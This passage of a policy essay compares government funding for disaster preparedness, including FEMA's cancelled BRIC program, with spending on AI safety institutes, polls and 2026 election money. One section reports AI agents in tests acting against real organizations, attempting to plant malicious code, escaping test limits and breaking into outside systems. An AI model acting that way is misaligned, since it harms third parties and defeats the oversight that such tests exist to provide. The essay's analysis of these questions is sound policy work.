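*GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) summarizes a 2026 GAO report on the delays. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, but it had closed out only 37 of them and reimbursed communities for only $62 million, or about 1% of the money available. FEMA took a median of seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. That figure understates the wait because it excludes about 700 applications, worth $2.2 billion, still in the last stage of review.

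GAO counts $2.5 billion as awarded, while the Congressional Research Service counts $1.0 billion as obligated for nearly the same number of projects. FEMA probably commits money to large projects in stages, so an award can far exceed the amount it has legally promised so far.

In 2012, Hurricane Sandy put eight feet of water on the main street of Highlands, New Jersey, a town of about 5,000 people. The town later designed a $16 million system of drains, pumps and wetlands, and in 2024 it learned it would receive $12 million from FEMA's BRIC program, nearly as much as its annual budget. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey 2026) reports that none of the money had arrived when FEMA canceled the program in 2025. Highlands then began to split the plan into pieces it might be able to pay for separately.

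When FEMA ended BRIC on April 4, 2025, it canceled every project selected since fiscal 2020 that had not yet received its money. Communities could finish fully funded projects already under construction, but they lost the money for fully funded projects that had not started construction.

After twenty states sued in July, FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended the BRIC program, "contrary to publicity otherwise". Judge Richard Stearns did not accept this. In August he barred the government from spending the program's money on anything else, and on December 11 he ruled the termination unlawful, partly because Congress had directed the spending.

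The ruling preserved BRIC but did not require FEMA to award any particular grant, and FEMA could still replace BRIC with another mitigation program. FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so the states returned to court in February 2026. On March 6 the U.S. District Court (2026) gave the agency 14 days to report the steps remaining to restore the program and 21 days to invite new applications. FEMA invited applications on March 25, two days before the deadline.

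The new round offered $1 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Of this, $757 million was for a national competition, with up to $20 million for each project and applications due by July 23 (FEMA, 2026). FEMA now wants projects that are ready to build and no longer accepts phased ones, according to the National Association of Counties article *Counties regroup after FEMA's resiliency grant program resumes*. This should speed up spending, but it favors places that can afford to finish engineering designs before they know whether they will get a grant.

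Restarting the old projects has been slow. A county official in Washington State told the association that nobody yet knew how the paused work would resume or whether its costs had risen. In late 2026, CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (2026) reported that FEMA was behind on approving major projects to protect Southern California from floods, earthquakes, fires and landslides. At the old median pace, towns that applied for the new round in July 2026 would receive awards between February and April 2027.

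### Voters, ideology and delay

The administration said BRIC was "wasteful and ineffective". PBS's *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program* quotes a FEMA statement that added that the program had become too bureaucratic under President Biden and had focused on "climate change" initiatives. FEMA (2026) described the restored program as a return to its original purpose under the law.

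The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit. FEMA's program reimbursed communities for $62 million in about five years, so it was not protecting them quickly, whatever its projects would eventually be worth. FEMA also gave applicants no advantage for a higher benefit-cost ratio. These are reasons to simplify the reviews or choose better projects, but canceling grants that communities had waited years to receive wasted much of the effort already spent on them and did not protect Highlands from its next flood.

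Ideology better explains the timing. The law, the set-aside and the slow reviews all predated 2025, while the cancellation came within three months of a change of president. But opposition to climate programs can't be the whole reason. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the administration had also refused for over a year to approve states' requests for post-disaster mitigation grants. They are the administration's political opponents, but the Congressional Research Service had also found almost no new mitigation funding approved in the ten months to January 2026. Such funding can pay for earthquake retrofits and tornado shelters, which have little to do with climate policy. A wish to make states and towns responsible for their own protection fits the wider halt better, and Lawrence describes FEMA as shifting responsibility to local governments.

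The cancellation was also part of a broader effort to cut federal grants. GAO's *DHS Grants*, published in September 2026, describes a presidential order in early 2025 to review and terminate grants across the government. In response, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, terminated some grants and paused others, disrupting some of its programs. BRIC may have been cancelled more because it was a grant program than because it funded preparedness.

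Voters probably did not demand the cancellation, since even most Trump voters in the survey by Gilens and colleagues favored preparedness over relief. But if voters rarely notice preparedness spending, a president can cancel it without expecting to lose many votes. That inattention can't explain why FEMA ended the program, however, because it would have made keeping the program just as safe politically.

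Delay made the program easier to cancel. FEMA had selected $4.6 billion in projects but obligated only $1.0 billion. The $3.6 billion difference matches the reported value of the projects that the cancellation halted. If FEMA had committed the money promptly, there would have been much less to take back. Only 37 grants had been closed out, so few towns had a finished project, such as a flood wall, to show voters or defend in Congress.

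According to FEDagent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program after Federal Court Order*, Stearns acknowledged in his March order that a budget freeze and staff shortages from layoffs had slowed the program's return. Political decisions therefore caused some of the delay in 2026, unlike the slow reviews before 2025.

Researchers could use the congressional elections of November 2026 to test whether voters punish politicians for canceling preparedness projects. They could compare the change in the Republican vote in counties where a selected project was canceled with the change in counties whose applications had narrowly failed. Both groups wanted the money, so they should be more like each other than like counties that never applied. A larger fall in the Republican vote in the counties with canceled projects would suggest that voters do punish politicians for taking preparedness away,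 even if they don't reward them for providing it.

### The Netherlands and Bangladesh

Some governments have kept paying for disaster protection for decades. In the Netherlands, a North Sea storm broke the dikes in 1953 and killed more than 1,800 people. Dutch engineers had already warned that the dikes were too low. The government appointed a commission within weeks, Parliament passed a law in 1958 to carry out its plan, and construction of the dams and storm barriers continued until 1997. The plan took decades, as in New Orleans, but Dutch governments kept funding it.

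Dutch regional water boards probably helped. They are elected bodies, some dating from the Middle Ages, that maintain dikes and levy their own taxes. Because water is their main job, they don't have to weigh dikes against schools. National law also sets safety standards for the main flood defenses and requires regular inspections, so a weak dike can be documented as a breach of the law before it fails. Since 2012 a separate national fund has paid for large water projects. No new catastrophe preceded the fund, although the memory of the 1953 flood and the river floods of the 1990s surely made it easier to create.

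Bangladesh built its cyclone warning and shelter system with far less money. A cyclone in 1970, when the country was still East Pakistan, killed at least 300,000 people. The Red Cross and the new government then organized thousands of volunteers to spread warnings and help people evacuate. Another cyclone still killed about 140,000 people in 1991. The country built many more shelters afterwards, and Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 people in 2007.

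That comparison overstates the shelters' effect, because the storms hit different stretches of coast with different surges, and roads, phones and forecasts also improved over those years. Still, such a large fall in deaths is hard to explain without better warnings and places to shelter.

Foreign donors paid for many of the shelters, much as Cohen and Werker recommend. Many shelters also serve as schools, so parents can see their value in years without a cyclone, and an official who builds one can get credit before a disaster. In the models where officials neglect work that voters can't see, this everyday benefit can be enough to lead an official to build a shelter.

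Both countries are well-known examples because their preparedness lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often a disaster leads to lasting preparedness. A fair estimate would require tracking what every country that suffered a comparable flood or cyclone spent over the next 30 years, including those that soon lost interest. The Dutch also have an unusually strong reason to keep paying, since about a quarter of their country lies below sea level. Water boards might achieve less in a place where only a few towns flood.

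The contrast with BRIC suggests that it matters whether the law provides steady funding and requires the work to be done. A Dutch water board can collect its tax every year, and the national standards oblige someone to repair a failing dike. BRIC's main source of money was a share of disaster aid, 6%, that the president "may" set aside but did not have to, and the Congressional Research Service found no new set-aside after March 2025. The court could stop FEMA from ending the program, but it did not order the president to add money to it.

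## What governments spend on AI safety capacity and how voters respond

AI safety capacity is the staff, test facilities, legal powers and plans a government could use to detect and limit serious harm from AI. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. Outside the European Union, it depends mostly on annual budgets and the voluntary cooperation of AI companies, so it has even less legal protection than BRIC had.

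### Budgets, staff and powers

Britain has one of the largest government bodies specializing in AI safety. The government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at an international summit that November. A new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The institute had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024. By July 2026, it had more than 100 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The institute's recruitment pages have listed its budget as about £66 million a year.

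AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop a dangerous system.

The American counterpart is much smaller. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. The same spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST's AI research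 as a whole at least $55 million.

The administration has requested $28.0 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, up from its current $11.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The request would cut NIST's total budget by 28%, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had requested, but raise CAISI's share of NIST's laboratory budget from 1.3% to 3.8%. The extra $17 million is about 5 cents per American, so the cost to taxpayers is unlikely to be what limits the center's funding.

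CAISI's budget is an imperfect measure of American safety spending. Three of the five focus areas NIST (2026) lists for the center are promoting AI adoption at home, promoting American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China. The budget also excludes model testing by intelligence agencies, whose own budgets are secret.

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission created in early 2024, has the strongest legal powers. It had more than 125 staff by 2025, but only one of its units specializes in AI safety, while others fund research or encourage businesses to use AI. Under the AI Act, the Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever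 is higher.

Singapore took a cheaper approach. In 2024 it gave the role of national AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a S$50 million research center opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. The center does research and testing but has no regulatory powers.

| Body | Created | Public money | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | About £66 million a year | None in statute |
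| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | None in statute |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022, safety role from 2024 | S$50 million for the whole center | None |

A fixed budget may also buy less testing as models improve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarizes a briefing in which AISI argued that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do, because results depend on how much computing power testers use. If the most informative tests are expensive, an institute with a flat budget has to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly.

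### Why computing budgets are a poor comparison

Governments have promised far larger sums for AI computing and research than for AI safety. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven large computing centers costing about €30 billion, according to a November 2026 report by the news agency Xinhua. Britain backed its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports domestic AI companies, with up to £500 million. The American government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), which is 500 times CAISI's appropriation.

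These ratios exaggerate the difference in priorities. The €30 billion is a one-time cost of building the computing centers, and private investors are meant to pay some of it, while AISI's £66 million recurs every year. If public funds cover a third of the construction cost and the equipment lasts five years, the public cost is €2 billion a year, which is still many times what any safety institute spends. A large gap can be sensible, though, because computers cost more than researchers, just as building a power station costs far more than inspecting it.

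The two categories also overlap, because safety researchers need computing power and a public computing center could supply it. As with relief and preparedness, the gap alone can't show that governments underinvest. Whether they do depends on what another £10 million of testing would achieve, and nobody has measured that the way engineers measure the return on a flood wall.

### What preceded the increases and cuts

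Governments created most of this capacity without a disaster to prompt them. The summit at Bletchley Park followed the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from AI researchers, and it gave Britain and the United States a deadline for announcements. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers greatly strengthened its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

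Changes of government altered the institutes' purposes more than their budgets. Labour kept Britain's institute and let it grow, but shifted its focus toward security. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. NIST, its parent agency, had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through resignations, early retirements and cuts to probationary staff. These losses were part of a general reduction in the federal workforce, so they are weak evidence that the administration was hostile to AI safety in particular.

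Official support for CAISI had returned by January 2026, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the center could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). On May 5, several leading developers voluntarily agreed to let CAISI see their models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a new model that turned out to be very good at finding weaknesses in software, probably did more than any budget debate to change American policy in spring 2026. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order Trump signed on June 2 as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defenses in response to such models. Trump had canceled a signing event for an earlier version in May. Fortune (2026) quotes him as not wanting to do "anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead.

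The delay weakened Trump's AI order. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the time companies are asked to give the government to examine a model fell from 90 days to 30. The review is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

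Later that month the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman also favored a higher figure. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

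### What the 2026 incidents changed

The most serious incidents came after these decisions. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute had run the test 122 times, and that in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. According to a follow-up by AISI (2026), in the worst case a model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

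AI companies had similar failures. OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported an incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company itself decided to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

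British politicians reacted quickly. In a letter dated September 4, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan described the incidents to Parliament and said that the country's ability to control AI had to advance along with the technology (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

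On October 12 the UK government announced a set of measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). They included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). The next day, Members of Parliament began taking evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

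The incidents probably sped up British legislation that was already under way. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) refers to new protections proposed under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, eight months before AISI's failed test. Having a bill already in Parliament makes a fast response much easier, but the committee still found major gaps in the government's powers in its November report.

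*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. AISI can see models only with their developers' permission, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The July incident strengthened the case for more public testing, but it happened during a test on AISI's own systems, so it also showed that testing carried risks. AISI has since had to improve its security and monitoring, which uses money and staff that could have gone to testing models.

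The United States responded to the incidents with promises. In August the White House finished the testing framework required by the June order, but it had not published the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to monitor their models, check those controls internally, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's language on models that hack other systems to the companies' recent disclosures.

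The accord creates no legal requirements, although it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it concerned the term federal agencies should use for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

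It is too early to say whether the incidents will raise American spending. The $28 million request and the $20 million bill both came before them, and Congress had still not settled the fiscal 2027 budget in early December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* gives December 11 as the date temporary funding expires. Such funding generally continues the previous year's levels, so even if Congress became much more worried about AI in July, CAISI could have received no additional money by December.

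### What polls ask and what they leave out

Large majorities say they want AI regulated. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The result is more convincing because respondents had to weigh rules against speed, but the question combined AI safety with data security, and some people may have cared only about their personal data.

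A Pew Research Center report from the same year found that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

British opinion is similar. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of people said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This ability is close to the "power to stop" that the Commons committee found missing a year and a half later, so public opposition is unlikely to explain why it was missing.

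These questions measure support but give little information about how important the issue is to voters. Gallup also asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and throughout 2025 about 1% or fewer named AI or advancing technology. That understates concern somewhat, because a person worried about losing a job to AI may answer "the economy". But it suggests that few people were choosing candidates based mainly on AI. Similarly, few Californians named flood control as a top issue when they approved their flood bonds.

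None of the questions is about public spending either. Regulation puts most of its direct costs on companies, while an institute needs public funding. Someone can want strict rules for AI without having an opinion on whether CAISI should get $10 million or $100 million, or without having heard of it.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 congressional elections were the first in which groups with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposed what it saw as excessive state regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

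Each side soon backed a winning candidate. In North Carolina's March primary, a group allied with Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly defeated a challenger, Nida Allam. In Illinois two weeks later, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

These results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI policy. Foushee was a sitting member of Congress and Bean a former one, so both were well known before the AI groups spent anything. Pro-Israel and cryptocurrency groups also spent large sums in the Illinois primaries. Finally, a group that backs candidates who are already ahead will have a good record even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

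The advertisements were often about subjects other than AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Its advertisements attacked his earlier work at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. A Democrat who turned against Bores because of them would have been reacting to immigration policy, even though the group had targeted him because of AI. The choice of subject may also mean that the group's strategists did not expect an attack on AI regulation to win many votes.

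Campaign spending can influence politicians without changing any votes. A legislator who sees $2 million go into a colleague's primary may avoid sponsoring an AI bill, whoever wins. Construction firms and local governments lobby for flood defense projects, but flood defense has no comparable industry that spends on elections to limit the government's powers.

General elections are even harder to interpret than primaries. Party loyalty decides most of them, and because both parties are divided over AI regulation, many voters could not clearly express a view on it by choosing a party.

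### Evaluators inside AI companies

Much of the capacity to test AI doesn't appear in public budgets, because the companies that build the models also test them and give selected outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

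These arrangements are company-funded only in a loose sense. The companies provide access, computing power and staff time, but METR has traditionally relied on donations and has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. The auditors that the September accord requires are more likely to be paid by the firms they examine.

The evaluators can publish unwelcome findings. In its October review of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was probably low, but said the report was far from adequate for ruling out that the models had dangerous aims. Some of METR's doubts came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, so an evaluator without inside access would not have seen them.

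The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for assessors who don't depend on developers' money. It proposes using research centers that already work for the Defense Department under contracts restricting outside work. The centers would also provide a check on the director of the National Security Agency, who under the June order both sets the classified standard for the most capable models and decides which models meet it.

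AI companies can invite outside evaluators to test their models, so counting only public money understates how much testing takes place. Flood defense has no close equivalent because no company produces the hazard. But a government can use the test results only if it receives them, and a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it. Outside evaluators also can't order a developer to stop.

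## Whether the disaster pattern would hold for AI safety

The argument that governments will neglect AI safety capacity until after a crisis has four premises:

1. AI safety capacity has a high expected return.
2. Officials gain little from building it early.
3. A crisis would release money and legal powers.
4. Capacity started after a crisis would come too late, or would guard against the wrong danger.

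A country can survive a flood, learn from it and build a better levee. The people most worried about AI think its worst disasters would leave no chance to recover and try again, which would make spending too late far more harmful than it is with floods.

### Whether the return is high

No estimate of the return on AI safety capacity has the kind of evidence that supports the 6:1 ratio for mitigation grants, because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much harm it would do, or how much of that harm the spending would prevent. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Wray, 2026, *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*), but these counts don't measure the loss from each incident or the chance of a far worse one.

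In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from published guesses about the probability of catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17% chance per century, or about 1.85% per decade, of a "global catastrophe" that kills at least 5 billion people. On these figures, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

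They propose spending less than $400 billion over the decade on a package of measures against all three dangers. They assume the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The ratios below are calculated from their figures.

| Cut in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
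|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on valuing distant generations.

These ratios describe the whole package, of which pandemic measures account for about $300 billion and AI for at most $10 billion. Past pandemics provide some basis for estimating what the pandemic measures are worth, but nobody can make the same kind of estimate for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year.

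At the cautious values in the first row, $10 billion spent on AI safety pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If AI poses a 1% risk per decade, as Ord's estimate implies, the spending would have to remove 0.15% of that risk. If the risk is a hundred times lower, the spending would have to remove 15% of it.

That threshold is low under Ord's estimate, but the spending could also do harm. If a test misses a danger, a developer may feel reassured and release the model, and an AI agent attacked real targets during one of the British institute's tests. The calculation would also justify almost any cheap measure with a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it can't show whether model testing is the best of them.

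Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, recommends spending much more. Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Federal agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones models a single extinction risk that arrives after a period of spending. The risk that remains is

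δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

Here δ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove, and G is total spending in years of GDP. The baseline is a 1% risk ten years away, with φ and ξ both 0.5.

| Assumption | Recommended spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
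| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

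These recommendations look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, and in the model it lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The draft's calculations appear to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. Counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the recommended spending would be 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and nothing for a 1% risk. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

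So it matters a great deal whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Lashkari points out that framing can bias such answers, and quotes critics who think the survey's questions assumed there was a lot to worry about. Lashkari also doubts the parallel with Covid-19, which killed identifiable people and had well-defined countermeasures.

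The effect of spending is even less certain than the size of the risk. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect at least 20 times that reduction from their package. The two packages address different dangers, but neither estimate comes from data. Both are also poor guides to budgets of a few million dollars, which pay for basics such as staff who can examine new models for the government. There is a good case for increasing those budgets, but the case for spending several percent of GDP depends on guesses.

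### Whether officials gain from acting early

Shulman and Thornley think politicians have little incentive to promote AI safety measures, much as they once had little incentive to act on climate change. One reason comes from Fox and Van Weelden's model, in which officials neglect rare crises because voters can't see the work of preventing them. AI testing is harder to see than a levee. If government testers find a dangerous flaw before a model's release, the developer can fix it privately and the public may never hear of it. In *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance*, the consultant Neely (2026) compares this to the years before Covid-19, when stockpiling masks gave politicians little to show voters.

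Officials could also lose support by acting, since Fishman and Klunover show why voters might punish a precaution that later looks unnecessary. A minister who delays a model that proves harmless would be easy to criticize. Some voters are also likely to distrust the government's motives. The title of an essay by Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, likens fear of AI to panic over the pandemic. Voters who agree would probably see a large safety budget as scaremongering, or as a favor to the companies that can best afford to comply with strict rules.

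Asteroid defense is a useful precedent because, like AI safety, it protects against a catastrophe that has never happened to a modern society. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) recounts that Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find 90% of large near-Earth objects by 2020 but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a spacecraft successfully changed an asteroid's path. Chevalier estimates that the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Yet only 9% of adults in a 2023 Pew survey opposed asteroid defense. Governments can evidently prepare for a catastrophe before one happens, but they may start late and spend little even with public approval.

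AI differs from asteroids and floods in ways that make it somewhat easier for governments to invest in preparedness. It is constantly in the news, and an official can get credit for a new institute at an international summit, as British ministers did in 2023. Unlike with natural hazards, governments can also shift much of the cost to the companies creating the risk, by legally requiring AI developers to pay for tests, reports and security.

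However, those companies can fight back, and spending in the 2026 elections suggests that some will. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that crisis capacity is undersupplied because its benefits are spread across society while its costs fall on the firms that have to slow down or keep staff on standby. Firms also dislike committing to fixed responses, which would weaken their position with regulators and competitors. Chevalier adds that countries may free ride on one another's safety research, or gain from racing ahead while others hold back.

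AI risks may also arrive within a single term of office, which should make officials care more. The mayor in the earlier example built flood defenses once the chance of a flood exceeded about 9% per term. After 2026, the chance of an AI incident embarrassing enough to threaten a minister's job could easily be that high. But Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe per century is only about 0.4% per four-year term, and voters couldn't remove anyone after a catastrophe that ended elections. Officials would die in it too, which gives them a personal reason for caution that a flood in someone else's district does not. Their electoral incentives still favor preparing for hacking and fraud over the worst cases.

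### When waiting makes sense

A small budget may also reflect good judgment. Lashkari notes that people learn more about the likelihood of an AI disaster as they adopt the technology. A government that waits can spend on the danger that actually appears. A test designed for chatbots in 2023, for example, may be of little use for agents that break into other companies' computers.

Suppose a test facility costs $100 million and has an even chance of suiting the systems that turn out to be dangerous. In a year the government will know whether it does. Waiting saves $50 million on average, because half the time the government never builds the facility. But a suitable facility would prevent a $10 billion disaster that might happen during that year. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the average loss from waiting is also $50 million (half of 1% of $10 billion). The government should therefore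 build immediately if the chance is above 1% and wait if it is below.

This is a much stronger reason to delay buying expensive, specialized equipment than to delay hiring people. A good researcher can move to a new problem when the danger changes. Someone also has to produce the information the government is waiting for, and outsiders can't learn much about an unreleased model without staff who can test it.

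Early spending on AI safety can be wasted, but it can also come under the influence of the companies it is meant to check. A government institute that needs AI companies' permission to test their models, and hires from the same small pool of experts, may design tests that the companies find easy to pass. A bigger budget would not fix this, but a legal right of access to the models might.

### What a crisis would release

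Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" for an incident that does limited harm but exposes a larger danger. Such a focusing event can lead to spending only if society can recover from it. A legislature could still fund preparedness after a cyberattack that cut off a city's water for a week, but it might not be able to after the loss of control over an AI system that nobody could shut down.

Some recoverable shocks have led governments to spend a great deal of money. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but the National Science Foundation's budget tripled only after the launch.

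Covid-19 is the main counterexample. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls urging colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. The test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Few people had a stake in that research and a pandemic had just killed millions, yet no global ban followed. Soares concluded that governments would do no better with AI, where enormous economic interests favor going ahead.

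The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that Covid-19 is only one case, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Other replies mentioned the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the bans on chemical weapons and on the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the repair of computers before the year 2000. One person recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. That would explain most of these successes, though not the slow spread of nuclear weapons, and it suggests that AI will be hard to limit. But building safety capacity requires much less of governments than a ban, so the failure to ban virus research is only weak evidence that they would refuse to pay for more testing.

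*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts, contrary to Soares, a strong reaction if an AI lab causes a major disaster. A good reason to expect this is that a disaster traced to one company's model would have an obvious culprit, whereas scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from.

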